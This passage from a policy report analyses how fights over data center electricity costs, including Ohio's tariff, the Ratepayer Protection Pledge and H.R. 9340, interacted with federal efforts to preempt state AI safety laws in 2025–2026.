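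The Ohio Consumers' Counsel took the opposite view, and its opinion deserves weight because its job is to keep household bills down. It says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs to households. The office is also critical of AEP. When the commission refused the rehearing, the office's head, Maureen Willis, said she was investigating a separate AEP rate case because the utility's infrastructure investment had nearly doubled in five years.

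AEP Ohio had wanted minimum payments that started at 90% of reserved capacity and a separate auction to buy power for data centers that did not choose their own supplier. Its settlement dropped the auction. The technology companies had offered a similar separation in their own settlement. In a later case, the commission issued an order that keeps the cost of supplying data centers without a chosen supplier from being passed on to other customers, the Athens County Independent reported.

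Utilities often have their own reasons for secrecy. The technology companies' Ohio settlement would have required AEP Ohio to publish its standard contracts and application forms. Alabama Power redacted every key term in the data center contracts it filed, according to Pomerantz. It also proposed that future contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators rejected them. Published forms would let outsiders see which terms a utility had changed for a favored customer, though not what any one company pays.

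In Louisiana, the utility Entergy and the AI company Meta wanted the same outcome, so the case is not evidence of which was stronger. Entergy got more than $3 billion of plants to earn a return on, without competing bids, and Meta got a large supply of power without having to argue for it in public.

### Why the results differed

The technology companies lost in Ohio, where the utility opposed them, and won in Louisiana, where the utility supported them. AEP, the Ohio utility, had also been on the winning side at FERC when the agency rejected Talen's plan for Susquehanna in 2024. These cases suggest that an AI company's best way to win at a state commission is to reach an agreement with the utility, but they are too few to prove it.

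The commissions also had different decisions to make. Louisiana's had to accept or refuse a single project that many officials wanted for a poor region, and no comparable project was waiting if Meta left. Ohio's was writing terms for a long queue of customers, so losing one would free scarce capacity for another. Several of the companies had already built in Ohio, which weakened any threat to leave. This matches Hacker and Pierson's view that business has most power over a government when it can easily leave.

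Texas's queue was closer in length to Ohio's, but developers in Texas had gas nearby and could plausibly do without the grid. They got better connection terms, but also a pause of unknown length.

Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which companies tend to win on issues few voters follow, explains less. Opponents filled Campbell and Coussan's meeting in Louisiana, and Meta still got its plants. In Ohio the questions were technical enough that few voters would have followed them, which should have helped the companies. But the utility, the commission's staff and the consumers' counsel all opposed the companies, and all three had lawyers and witnesses who understood the terms.

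Of the six channels, only sunk commitments clearly links these cases to AI safety rules. Meta has a 15-year contract, and data centers under Ohio's tariff owe minimum payments for up to 12 years even if they use little power. But as at Crane, the payments under Ohio's tariff are too small relative to the cost of chips to give a developer much reason to fight safety rules.

Louisiana gave favorable treatment in return for investment, in the form of a set of gas plants. As at FERC, the regulators had no model safety rule to offer, so a trade involving one would also have required a governor or legislators, and nothing in the three records suggests that any took part. The Data Center Coalition argued for the companies in both Ohio and Washington, which shows that they used the same organization only within electricity policy. Ohio's tariff and Abbott's pause, like FERC's orders, resemble the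 reverse channel but do not concern model safety.

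## The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the bill that followed

In 2025 Ohio's commission ordered large data centers to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, over the objections of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. On March 4, 2026, about eight months later, those four companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for their power nationwide whether they used it or not. OpenAI, Oracle and xAI also signed. President Trump had announced the pledge in his State of the Union address the week before.

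The same day, Trump issued Proclamation 11014, published as the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In it, he declared that the companies "guarantee" that their data centers will not raise household electricity costs. The proclamation makes the pledge national policy and records that seven companies accepted it, but it assigns no agency to check compliance. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, the White House also announced no audits, penalties or method for deciding how much payment is enough.

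### What the companies promised

The pledge has five parts, and the White House left room for interpretation in each.

| Subject | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New power | Build, bring or buy new supply for the companies' new demand and pay its full cost | No date by which the new plants must run |
| Grid upgrades | Pay for all the new lines and equipment their data centers require | No method for deciding which upgrades those are |
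| Unused power | Pay separate rates whether or not they use the electricity | Companies "voluntarily negotiate" the rates |
| Local jobs | Hire locally and set up training programs | No number of jobs |
| Emergencies | Make backup generators available when power is short | Only "whenever possible" |

Taken literally, the promise on unused power would cost the companies more than Ohio's tariff does. The customer in the earlier example reserves 100 megawatts, uses 40 and pays $10 per kilowatt per month. Paying for all 100 megawatts would cost it $1 million a month. Ohio's formula makes a customer of that size pay for at least 82.5 megawatts, slightly less than a flat 85%, or $825,000 a month. Virginia's rules are looser on generation. In November 2025 its commission created a rate class that will require customers of 25 megawatts or more to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution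 they contract for, but only 60% of the generation, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). Because the companies promised only to pay the rates they negotiate, either state's minimum would satisfy the pledge.

Much of the pledge repeated earlier offers. Google had been signing contracts with minimum payments and upfront collateral since early 2025. Microsoft was backing a Wisconsin utility's plan to charge very large customers the full cost of serving them. When the pledge was signed, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, described Amazon's part in rate cases in five states, including Ohio, and its long contracts with minimum payments. In Ohio, though, Amazon had signed the losing settlement, which set a lower minimum payment than the winning one.

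The pledge may have some effect even without enforcement, because a consumer advocate can now quote a signatory's promise back to it when the company asks a state commission for easier terms.

### The July expansion

On July 23 Trump announced that more than 200 others had joined. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counted 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors, all Republicans. Spokespeople for the Democratic governors of Maryland and Pennsylvania, who had joined an earlier White House agreement on PJM, said the administration had not invited them. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* now puts the total at more than 300 organizations, which deliver about 80% of the power American homes and businesses use.

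Utilities matter because they propose the rates that state commissions approve. Jeff Dennis, who runs the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the new members could help the pledge at institutions with the authority "to actually give teeth to it". He added that utilities disagree about whether a customer may buy its own power on the market. Where a utility doesn't allow this, a data center company can keep its promise of new supply only through that utility.

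The governors committed themselves to less than the companies did. In an addendum published by the White House, they agreed to apply the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions. Some of them have little power to do so. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, signed, but voters elect the commissioners who set rates there.

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, did not sign the pledge but went further. In June he announced standards under which data center developers would bear the full cost of new generation built for them. He wants a law requiring developers to meet the standards to keep a state tax exemption. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a projection that the exemption will cost more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so the state could withhold a valuable benefit from a company that broke its word.

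### Anthropic's separate commitment

Anthropic was not among the first seven signatories and was still not on the White House list in late November. The list does not include a reason. Power Magazine mentioned the company's dispute with the Pentagon when it noted the absence, but offered no evidence that the dispute caused it.

Anthropic had published its own commitment on February 11, three weeks before the signing. It promised to bring new generation online to match the demand of its data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them. Where it could not add enough supply, it would "estimate and cover" the price increases it caused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). The White House was already discussing a similar promise with large technology companies, as Plautz (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges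 to cover data center electricity costs*.

Covering price increases goes beyond any of the pledge's five parts. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out how to measure and address the effects of the computing it leases, which is most of what it uses. Amazon, Google and xAI own much of that computing and have signed the pledge, so their promises apply to those data centers. Nscale, whose West Virginia campus is the site of Anthropic's reported 460-megawatt deal, is not on the White House list, although the campus is due to have its own power plant.

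### Data centers and household bills

Whether data centers have raised household bills depends on the region. A Charles River Associates study for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities, found that average residential rates roughly kept up with inflation over the past five years, according to Power Magazine's summary. The study found the largest increases in California, mostly because of wildfire spending, and in the Northeast, mostly because of swings in wholesale prices. The institute's members profit from data center growth, so the findings deserve some caution, but the Lawrence Berkeley researchers also found that prices had generally fallen in the states with the most data center growth.

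PJM was the exception. Forecasts of data center demand contributed to an 833% rise in its benchmark capacity price between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years. The price rose another 22% the year after, to about 11 times its 2024–25 level. In the year to October 2025, residential rates rose more in Maryland (18.4%) and Pennsylvania (17.5%) than in any other state. Most utilities in those states own no power plants and pass the capacity price on to customers.

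New demand can lower bills in some regions and raise them in others because regions recover costs differently. Where a utility has spare capacity, a new data center adds little cost and helps pay for plants and lines that already exist. In a capacity auction, every buyer pays the same price, so new demand can raise what existing customers pay for power they were already using.

Suppose a region's existing customers need 100 gigawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt per day, which costs them $5 million a day. New data centers then add 5 gigawatts of demand, which pushes the price up to $100. The data centers pay the full price of what they use, $500,000 a day, but the existing customers' bill for the same 100 gigawatts doubles to $10 million a day.

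These data centers have covered their own costs by any ordinary standard, but household bills have still gone up. Charles River Associates noted that PJM's market design does not allow the grid operator to charge such an increase to the data centers that caused it. Dominion Energy's customers, mostly in Virginia, avoided most of the increase even though the capacity price in their area rose 798%. Dominion owns plants that earn the higher price, which offsets much of what it pays.

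The companies' promise of new supply would solve this problem if the new plants opened when the data centers did. But the pledge has no deadline, and new plants take years to build. In the example, a three-year delay would cost other customers about $5.5 billion. In January the White House and the governors of PJM's states had urged the grid operator to hold a special auction for new plants, with data centers bearing more of the cost. FERC froze that auction in the autumn.

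The future risk to bills is greater than national averages so far suggest. The consultancy ICF projected that residential rates would rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 without new tariffs, according to Klaus and MacCarthy. Rates could rise even if data centers have lowered prices in some states so far, because spare capacity runs out.

Most of the evidence the White House has offered for the pledge does not show whether it works. In *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the White House credited the pledge with "real relief" in seven states. But Louisiana's commission had approved the gas plants for Meta more than six months before the signing. Indiana's regulators had also approved an Amazon agreement before the signing, and that agreement accounts for about $1 billion of the $1.4 billion in savings claimed there.

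The White House's claim that Meta pays all the costs of connecting its Louisiana data center also leaves out the main risk, which is that roughly $1.5 billion could remain unpaid on the gas plants when Meta's contract ends.

### What the bill would require

On June 18, 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced H.R. 9340 to put part of the pledge into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would add a new standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which lists policies that state regulators must consider but need not adopt.

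Under the standard, a utility would set a large customer's rates to recover the full extra cost of any plant or line needed to serve it, even if the customer ended its contract early. The utility would also have to obtain financial guarantees or contributions before building. If Louisiana had applied this standard to Meta, the company would have had to cover the gas plants' full cost, including whatever remained after 15 years.

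The standard covers customers that need at least 100 megawatts at a single site or campus, four times the threshold in the Ohio and Virginia rules. That includes the largest AI data centers, but a company could avoid the standard by spreading its demand over several smaller sites. The standard applies only to contracts that customers request or sign after the bill becomes law.

State commissions would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to finish, and could then reject it. The bill exempts a state that has already adopted something comparable, held a proceeding to consider it, or voted on it in the legislature, even if the vote was against. By November 2025 regulators had approved 36 special tariffs or service rules for large customers, so many utilities would probably be exempt.

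Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, as Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. The bill would probably do least about PJM's capacity prices. The standard concerns plants and lines that a utility needs to serve a customer, but households in much of PJM pay more because an auction price went up.

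### The committee changes and the House vote

The bill first applied to any large electricity user, including steel mills. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed it to facilities that use power mainly for data storage and computing. The American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups then dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

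Google and Microsoft had backed the bill, but technology companies had long argued that regulators should treat data centers like other large customers, an argument the data center industry had lost in Ohio. *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) suggested that the change could also give opponents grounds for a lawsuit. The next day, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the industry objected to the late changes.

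The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) announced on July 21 that it had approved the bill by 52 votes to none. The full House passed it on September 16 by 417 to 3, with only progressive Democrats opposed. Portuondo and Davidson (2026) report in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* that Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders for a vote before the November elections.

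### Two blocked bills in the Senate

The next day Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected because states could ignore the standard. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead, which would require large customers to pay for the infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to that (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026).

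On September 30 Republicans tried again to take up the bill, but the vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 they needed. Four Democrats voted with them. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless", while the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on it again by early December.

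### Who lobbied

More than 200 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same months of 2025. About three dozen, including Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute, reported lobbying on H.R. 9340. Cama (2026) reported the counts in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*.

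The growth in these numbers is a poor measure of the AI companies' own efforts, because utilities were among the most active lobbyists, and electric cooperatives, real estate developers and labor unions also took part. The reports also do not show what anyone spent on data center lobbying, because each organization gives only one total for the quarter. Pacific Gas and Electric's $3.5 million was the largest total in the energy sector, but that figure covers all of its lobbying.

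The reports also leave out most of the fight over whether to single out data centers, which was the most contested stage. The quarter ended 12 days after Evans and Castor introduced the bill, and the committee did not narrow it until July. Some groups had started before the bill was introduced, because a House subcommittee held a hearing on a draft in April.

### Public anger or protection from binding law

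One explanation is that public anger forced the companies to make the pledge. In a Marquette University poll in February 2026, 70% of Wisconsin voters said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55% six months earlier. In 2025, local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in potential investment. Companies that had fought a separate data center tariff in Ohio then promised to negotiate separate rates everywhere.

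Klaus and MacCarthy think the signatories hoped to make it politically safe for officials to protect ratepayers while still supporting AI. The Brookings Institution published their article and disclosed with it that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors. Husted made much the same case to the Senate, saying that if people believed every data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground.

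The other explanation is that the companies offered a weak promise to head off a binding law. Trump had described the pledge as "PR help" (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). The House bill, the main proposal in Congress, followed the pledge's approach by asking states to consider what the companies had already said they would do. Heinrich's mandatory version never came to a vote.

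This second explanation holds only if a binding federal law would otherwise have had a chance, which is doubtful. Republicans controlled the Senate, and in June the chairman of its energy committee, Mike Lee, said data center legislation was not a priority for him. States have most of the authority over retail rates, and the pledge did not stop them from acting. New York paused permits for the largest data centers in the same month that Trump expanded the pledge.

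Public anger therefore better explains why the companies signed, although some had already accepted much of what they promised. The administration is responsible for much of the weakness, because it settled for a non-binding promise and then supported a bill that states could decline to follow. If the companies wanted to calm the public, they have had little success. Worland called the pledge "tinkering around the edges", and electricity bills are only part of the complaint. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed data center construction. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources as a reason, and only 15% mentioned higher utility or energy costs.

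### Links to AI safety rules

There is more sign of crowding out here than in the earlier cases. The House passed its first major bill on the costs of AI when voters were worried about both cost and safety. Portuondo and Davidson reported that the Energy and Commerce chairman, Brett Guthrie, argued behind the scenes that the bill fitted the White House's aims, while Trump was attacking AI regulation. Voting on electricity costs let members respond to anxiety about AI without regulating any models. But there is no sign that the House dropped a safety bill to make room for this one, and the vote could still lead to further action on AI.

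The pledge involved an exchange within energy policy only, in which the companies promised to pay their costs and the administration promised quick approvals. At the signing, Trump suggested that the pledge's success would depend on how quickly the government issued permits, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright urged the four FERC commissioners in the room to "get us approvals". The chief operating officer of OpenAI and the presidents of Google and Meta also attended. Such access could also help a company on AI safety rules, as the shared machinery channel would predict, but nothing on record from the event suggests that the executives raised the subject.

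If the companies kept their promise to pay for unused power, each signatory's sunk commitments would grow. As in Ohio, the amounts are small compared with the cost of chips.

H.R. 9340 deals only with electricity, so it is not an example of bundling. The White House, however, asked Congress to put the pledge into law as part of a plan that would also limit state AI laws.

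## The White House plan that joined electricity bills to limits on state AI laws

The White House published that plan, its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on March 20, 2026, sixteen days after the seven companies signed the pledge. The three-page document makes a little over 30 recommendations to Congress, including shielding households from data centers' electricity costs, speeding up permits for the power plants that serve data centers, and preempting (overriding) state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

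If Congress had put the whole plan into one bill, members who wanted to protect households from higher electricity costs would also have had to vote for limits on state AI laws. The plan comes closer to bundling than any of the earlier cases.

### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage risk, including their cybersecurity and the safeguards they build into their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*).

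Each company writes its own plan under SB 53, so the law's strictness depends partly on what the company is willing to promise. But the state can enforce that promise, whereas nobody enforces the pledge on electricity. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also regulate the safety of frontier models.

A developer cannot avoid these state AI laws by building its data centers elsewhere, so to get relief it has to persuade each legislature to change its law or get Congress to override all the laws.

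### Failed attempts in 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the ban on the basis of federal spending, not electricity. He said it would protect the bill's $500 million investment in AI systems from state laws, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*.

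Some Senate Republicans had doubts, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who said her state needed its protections. The effort failed that summer. In September, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, was still arguing that the United States could not produce the next generation of AI under "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", as Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) reported.

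Republicans tried again in November, circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). By early December they had dropped the idea from the annual defense bill. Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025) reported that Democrats on Guthrie's committee urged FERC that week to protect families from the grid costs of data centers. The committee was therefore dealing with both subjects, but its Democrats raised electricity costs separately, with a regulator that has no say over AI laws.

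Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told his special adviser on AI and his science adviser to draft recommendations for a uniform federal policy. Those recommendations became the March framework, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The order also pressured states to favor the industry. EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it was still contesting federal preemption in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

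The White House also resisted state lawmakers in Trump's own party, including Doug Fiefia, who had proposed an AI bill in Utah. Its general complaint was that state laws burden innovation. In Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that only Congress could give innovators the certainty they needed.

### What the White House asked for on electricity

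The White House asked Congress to ensure that "residential ratepayers do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new AI data centers, according to the text of *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Read literally, this goes further than the pledge, because it would also protect households when data centers pay their own costs but raise prices in PJM's capacity auction. Anthropic's promise to cover price increases comes closer to this request than the pledge does.

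The White House may have had only the narrower promise in mind. Kraus reported that Kratsios said the administration wanted Congress to "codify the Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

The plan next recommends faster federal permits so that AI developers can build or buy power plants on site, which would suit companies that want to run data centers without waiting for a grid connection. Households would be protected from higher bills and developers would get power sooner, much the same exchange the administration had offered the companies when they signed the pledge.

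### What it asked for on state AI laws

The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". It named three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon"
- penalize developers when somebody else breaks the law using their models
- unduly burden uses of AI that would be lawful without it

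Kraus thinks the ban on regulating development would probably override SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety plan. He thinks it is less likely to override the law's incident-reporting requirement, because the reports concern models already in use.

The White House plan could end developers' duty to publish safety plans in California without creating a federal one. The White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Its main recommendation on severe risks was that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and make plans to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers.

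The White House plan left states their zoning laws and their authority to decide where AI infrastructure goes. The Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, argues that the 2025 House ban would have taken away much of the states' and towns' power to restrict data centers. That reading is disputable because the ban targeted laws on AI systems. But the 2026 wording addresses the concern directly, and by then local opposition had delayed or blocked many projects.

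If the White House added the exception because of that opposition, the politics of data centers weakened its preemption plan. Exempting zoning also made it easier for Republicans to support preemption without having to tell their voters that they had given up control over local land.

The exception may be narrow. Kraus notes that it covers decisions about where to put a data center, and the White House could claim that other data center laws regulate AI development. New York's pause on environmental permits for the largest data centers, which began four months later, is hard to classify because it temporarily determines whether anyone can build one but is not a zoning law.

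### What the companies wanted from Washington

US technology companies urged Congress in 2025 to override state AI laws and keep federal rules light, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. They had made a similar request about privacy.

The largest companies were less united about federal power over electricity. In FERC proceedings, OpenAI had asked for a national fast track for its largest projects, while Amazon and Meta had avoided endorsing a stronger federal role.

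Hacker and Pierson's point that employers have more power over states than over Congress helps explain the difference. A company choosing a site for a data center still has that power, so it has reason to leave electricity to the states. It lacks the same leverage against a law like SB 53, so Congress is the obvious place to seek relief.

OpenAI therefore had more to gain than Amazon or Meta from a White House that promised faster federal action on electricity as well as preemption of state AI laws. Its argument to FERC about competition with China also resembled the case that Republicans such as Issa made for preemption, warning that state AI laws would cause the country to lose its technological lead.

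Nobody involved appears to have said the electricity measures were offered in exchange for preemption. Kraus lists paying more for electricity among the plan's heaviest demands on the industry, so the plan can be read as a trade in which companies cover their power costs and escape state AI laws. But the companies had already promised at the White House to cover those costs, so in such a trade they would have been offering a commitment they had just made.

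### The House draft of June 2026

Some Republicans tried to put both subjects in one bill. Blackburn's draft AI bill would have written the pledge into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. It would also have created a duty of care for chatbot developers and kept any state child safety law stronger than its own. By August, no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber.

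The most developed bill on frontier models dealt mainly with model safety and effects on workers rather than electricity. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other members, two from each party, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

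For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would have created federal duties that the March framework lacked. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework covering the security of its unreleased models, its response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight.

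The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It also provides for audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected.

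Developers that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, or 73% of the revenue of a company just large enough to be covered. The largest developers could bear that penalty much more easily. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power, and $365 million is about 2.4% of that maximum.

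The table compares how the two proposals would affect state rules. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and Colorado's AI Act requires businesses to assess the AI they use in decisions such as hiring. The entries for the March framework are partly interpretation, because the White House named no state laws in it.

| State rule | White House framework, March | House draft, June |
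|---|---|---|
| Safety plans for frontier models (SB 53) | Probably overridden, with no federal equivalent | Replaced by a federal requirement |
| Incident reports (SB 53) | Less likely to be overridden | Frontier safety law "federalized" |
| Training data summaries (AB 2013) | Probably overridden | Overridden for three years |
| Rules for businesses that use AI (Colorado) | Probably a target | Left alone |
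| Zoning for data centers | Left to the states | Outside the draft's subject |

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the text does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

Under this wording, a state could enforce the federal standard but could not raise it. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, said the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026, no state could have responded to a new danger in how companies develop models until the end of 2029, unless Congress acted first.

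Supporters could reply that the federal rules would cover every large American developer, including in states with no frontier law, and that audits twice a year add substantially to a plan the company writes itself. The draft might well have been stricter than SB 53 on the most dangerous models. The disagreement was about whether those gains were worth three years without new state laws.

### Congress separates the two subjects

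House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that leaders of both parties were also unenthusiastic, saying they wanted something more comprehensive. But in September the House almost unanimously passed H.R. 9340, the electricity bill based on the pledge, even though it covered only one part of the White House plan.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four others formally introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the same subject as the June draft, which had not been formally introduced. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The sponsors still wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

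St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) reported that on September 15, the day before the House voted on data center costs, Congress was still debating AI regulation and no vote was expected soon. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the elections. The Senate then blocked H.R. 9340.

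Energy legislation then moved forward again, without preemption. On December 3, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law limits the length and scope of environmental reviews and makes it harder to sue over permits. It also expands federal authority to approve large transmission lines (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026).

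Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects* reported that data center developers will have to pay for the generation and transmission their facilities need. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, said the aim is to keep new AI data centers from increasing consumers' bills. Whether the law achieves that depends on the federal agencies that carry it out. Geman expects companies to lobby them over what data centers pay for grid services.

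In less than nine months, Congress had enacted versions of both energy requests in the March framework. State AI laws were still in force, and none of the new law's reported provisions concerns them.

The bargain behind the law also involved only energy policy. The law protects permits already issued, which mattered to renewable energy groups and to Democrats angry at the administration's treatment of wind and solar projects. Martin Heinrich, the Democratic senator who had objected to H.R. 9340 because states could ignore it, was one of the sponsors. Most Democrats still voted against the law, many of them worried that it would weaken environmental protection, but supporters found enough votes without adding AI to the bill.

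Congress gave federal officials more power to override states on where transmission lines go, a decision states have guarded for decades, but it would not stop California from requiring an AI company to follow its own safety plan.

### Why AI safety legislation stalled

Electricity may have taken up time and political energy that Congress would otherwise have spent on AI safety. Some lawmakers interested in AI did concentrate on data centers. Boudreaux reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, had written to SpaceXAI about pollution from its data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi. Representative Ro Khanna, who had urged Anthropic to adopt policies that respect human dignity, introduced a Data Center Bill of Rights.

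The timing does not fit this explanation well. Preemption failed twice in 2025, before the House had any major bill on data center costs to consider, and Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft two weeks before Evans and Castor introduced H.R. 9340. According to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, the chairman of the Senate energy committee was in no hurry to take up data center legislation in June, and Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, thought FERC's action that month gave everyone "a little bit of a breather". Since senators saw so little urgency in electricity legislation, it is unlikely to have crowded AI safety out of the Senate's schedule.

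A bill with as much House support as H.R. 9340 had also needs little bargaining on the floor. No frontier safety bill was ready to take its place, since none had left committee by August. Boudreaux blamed the poor prospects of an AI bill on a large backlog of other legislation, of which data centers were only a small part.

Another possibility is that safety legislation lacked the votes regardless. The White House opposed AI rules that it thought would "harm innovation", and the reviews of new frontier models that Trump ordered in early June were voluntary for the companies. Neither party's leaders embraced the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A bill with mandatory safety rules would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and probably the president's signature.

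Preemption made those votes harder to get. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI, but opposed it because of the limits on states. Groups like his would normally support a federal safety law. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

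Preemption drove away Democrats and safety groups, but dropping it might not have solved the problem, because it also made federal safety rules attractive to Republicans and, presumably, to many developers. Without it, sponsors would have had to persuade a White House that wanted fewer rules to accept new ones and leave California's in place. Congress never voted on a safety bill without preemption, so the number of Republicans who would have backed one is unknown.

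The dispute over preemption best explains why the June draft failed, and weak support for mandatory rules is a good reason to doubt that a different draft would have passed. Energy legislation was delayed for different reasons. Senate Democrats objected to H.R. 9340, and Republicans disagreed among themselves over other data center bills. After at least one Republican objected, House leaders pulled a bill that would have exempted data centers from standard environmental regulation, according to E&E News' *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*. The bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, said it was pulled for logistical reasons.

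### From the plan to the six channels

The White House's three-page plan clearly bundled electricity policy with preemption of state AI laws. The companies' importance to electricity policy may have helped them get both subjects into the plan, but Congress passed the energy measures separately and left state AI laws alone.

There is some evidence that the same people worked on both electricity and state AI laws, though inside government. Kratsios promoted preemption and the pledge, and Guthrie led the committee that handled both the 2025 ban and H.R. 9340. A good relationship with either man could help the companies on both subjects. Crowding out probably had a small effect on Congress's attention and no clear effect on the result.

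Because the White House plan made an exception for zoning, a state that lost its frontier safety law would have kept the power to decide where a data center goes. The state could try to use that power to get safety commitments from the developer.

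## Making data center approval depend on AI safety rules

Officials who control a site or a power connection can attach conditions to their approval. In Ohio, New York and the other cases so far, they have mostly asked developers to protect household bills and the grid. They could also ask for AI safety measures, and for six months in 2025 the federal government planned to do so on its own land.

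### Federal land in exchange for model evaluations

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on their land that could hold a frontier AI data center, one able to produce a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the leases. The government aimed to finish all the permits by the end of 2025 and have the data centers at full capacity two years later.

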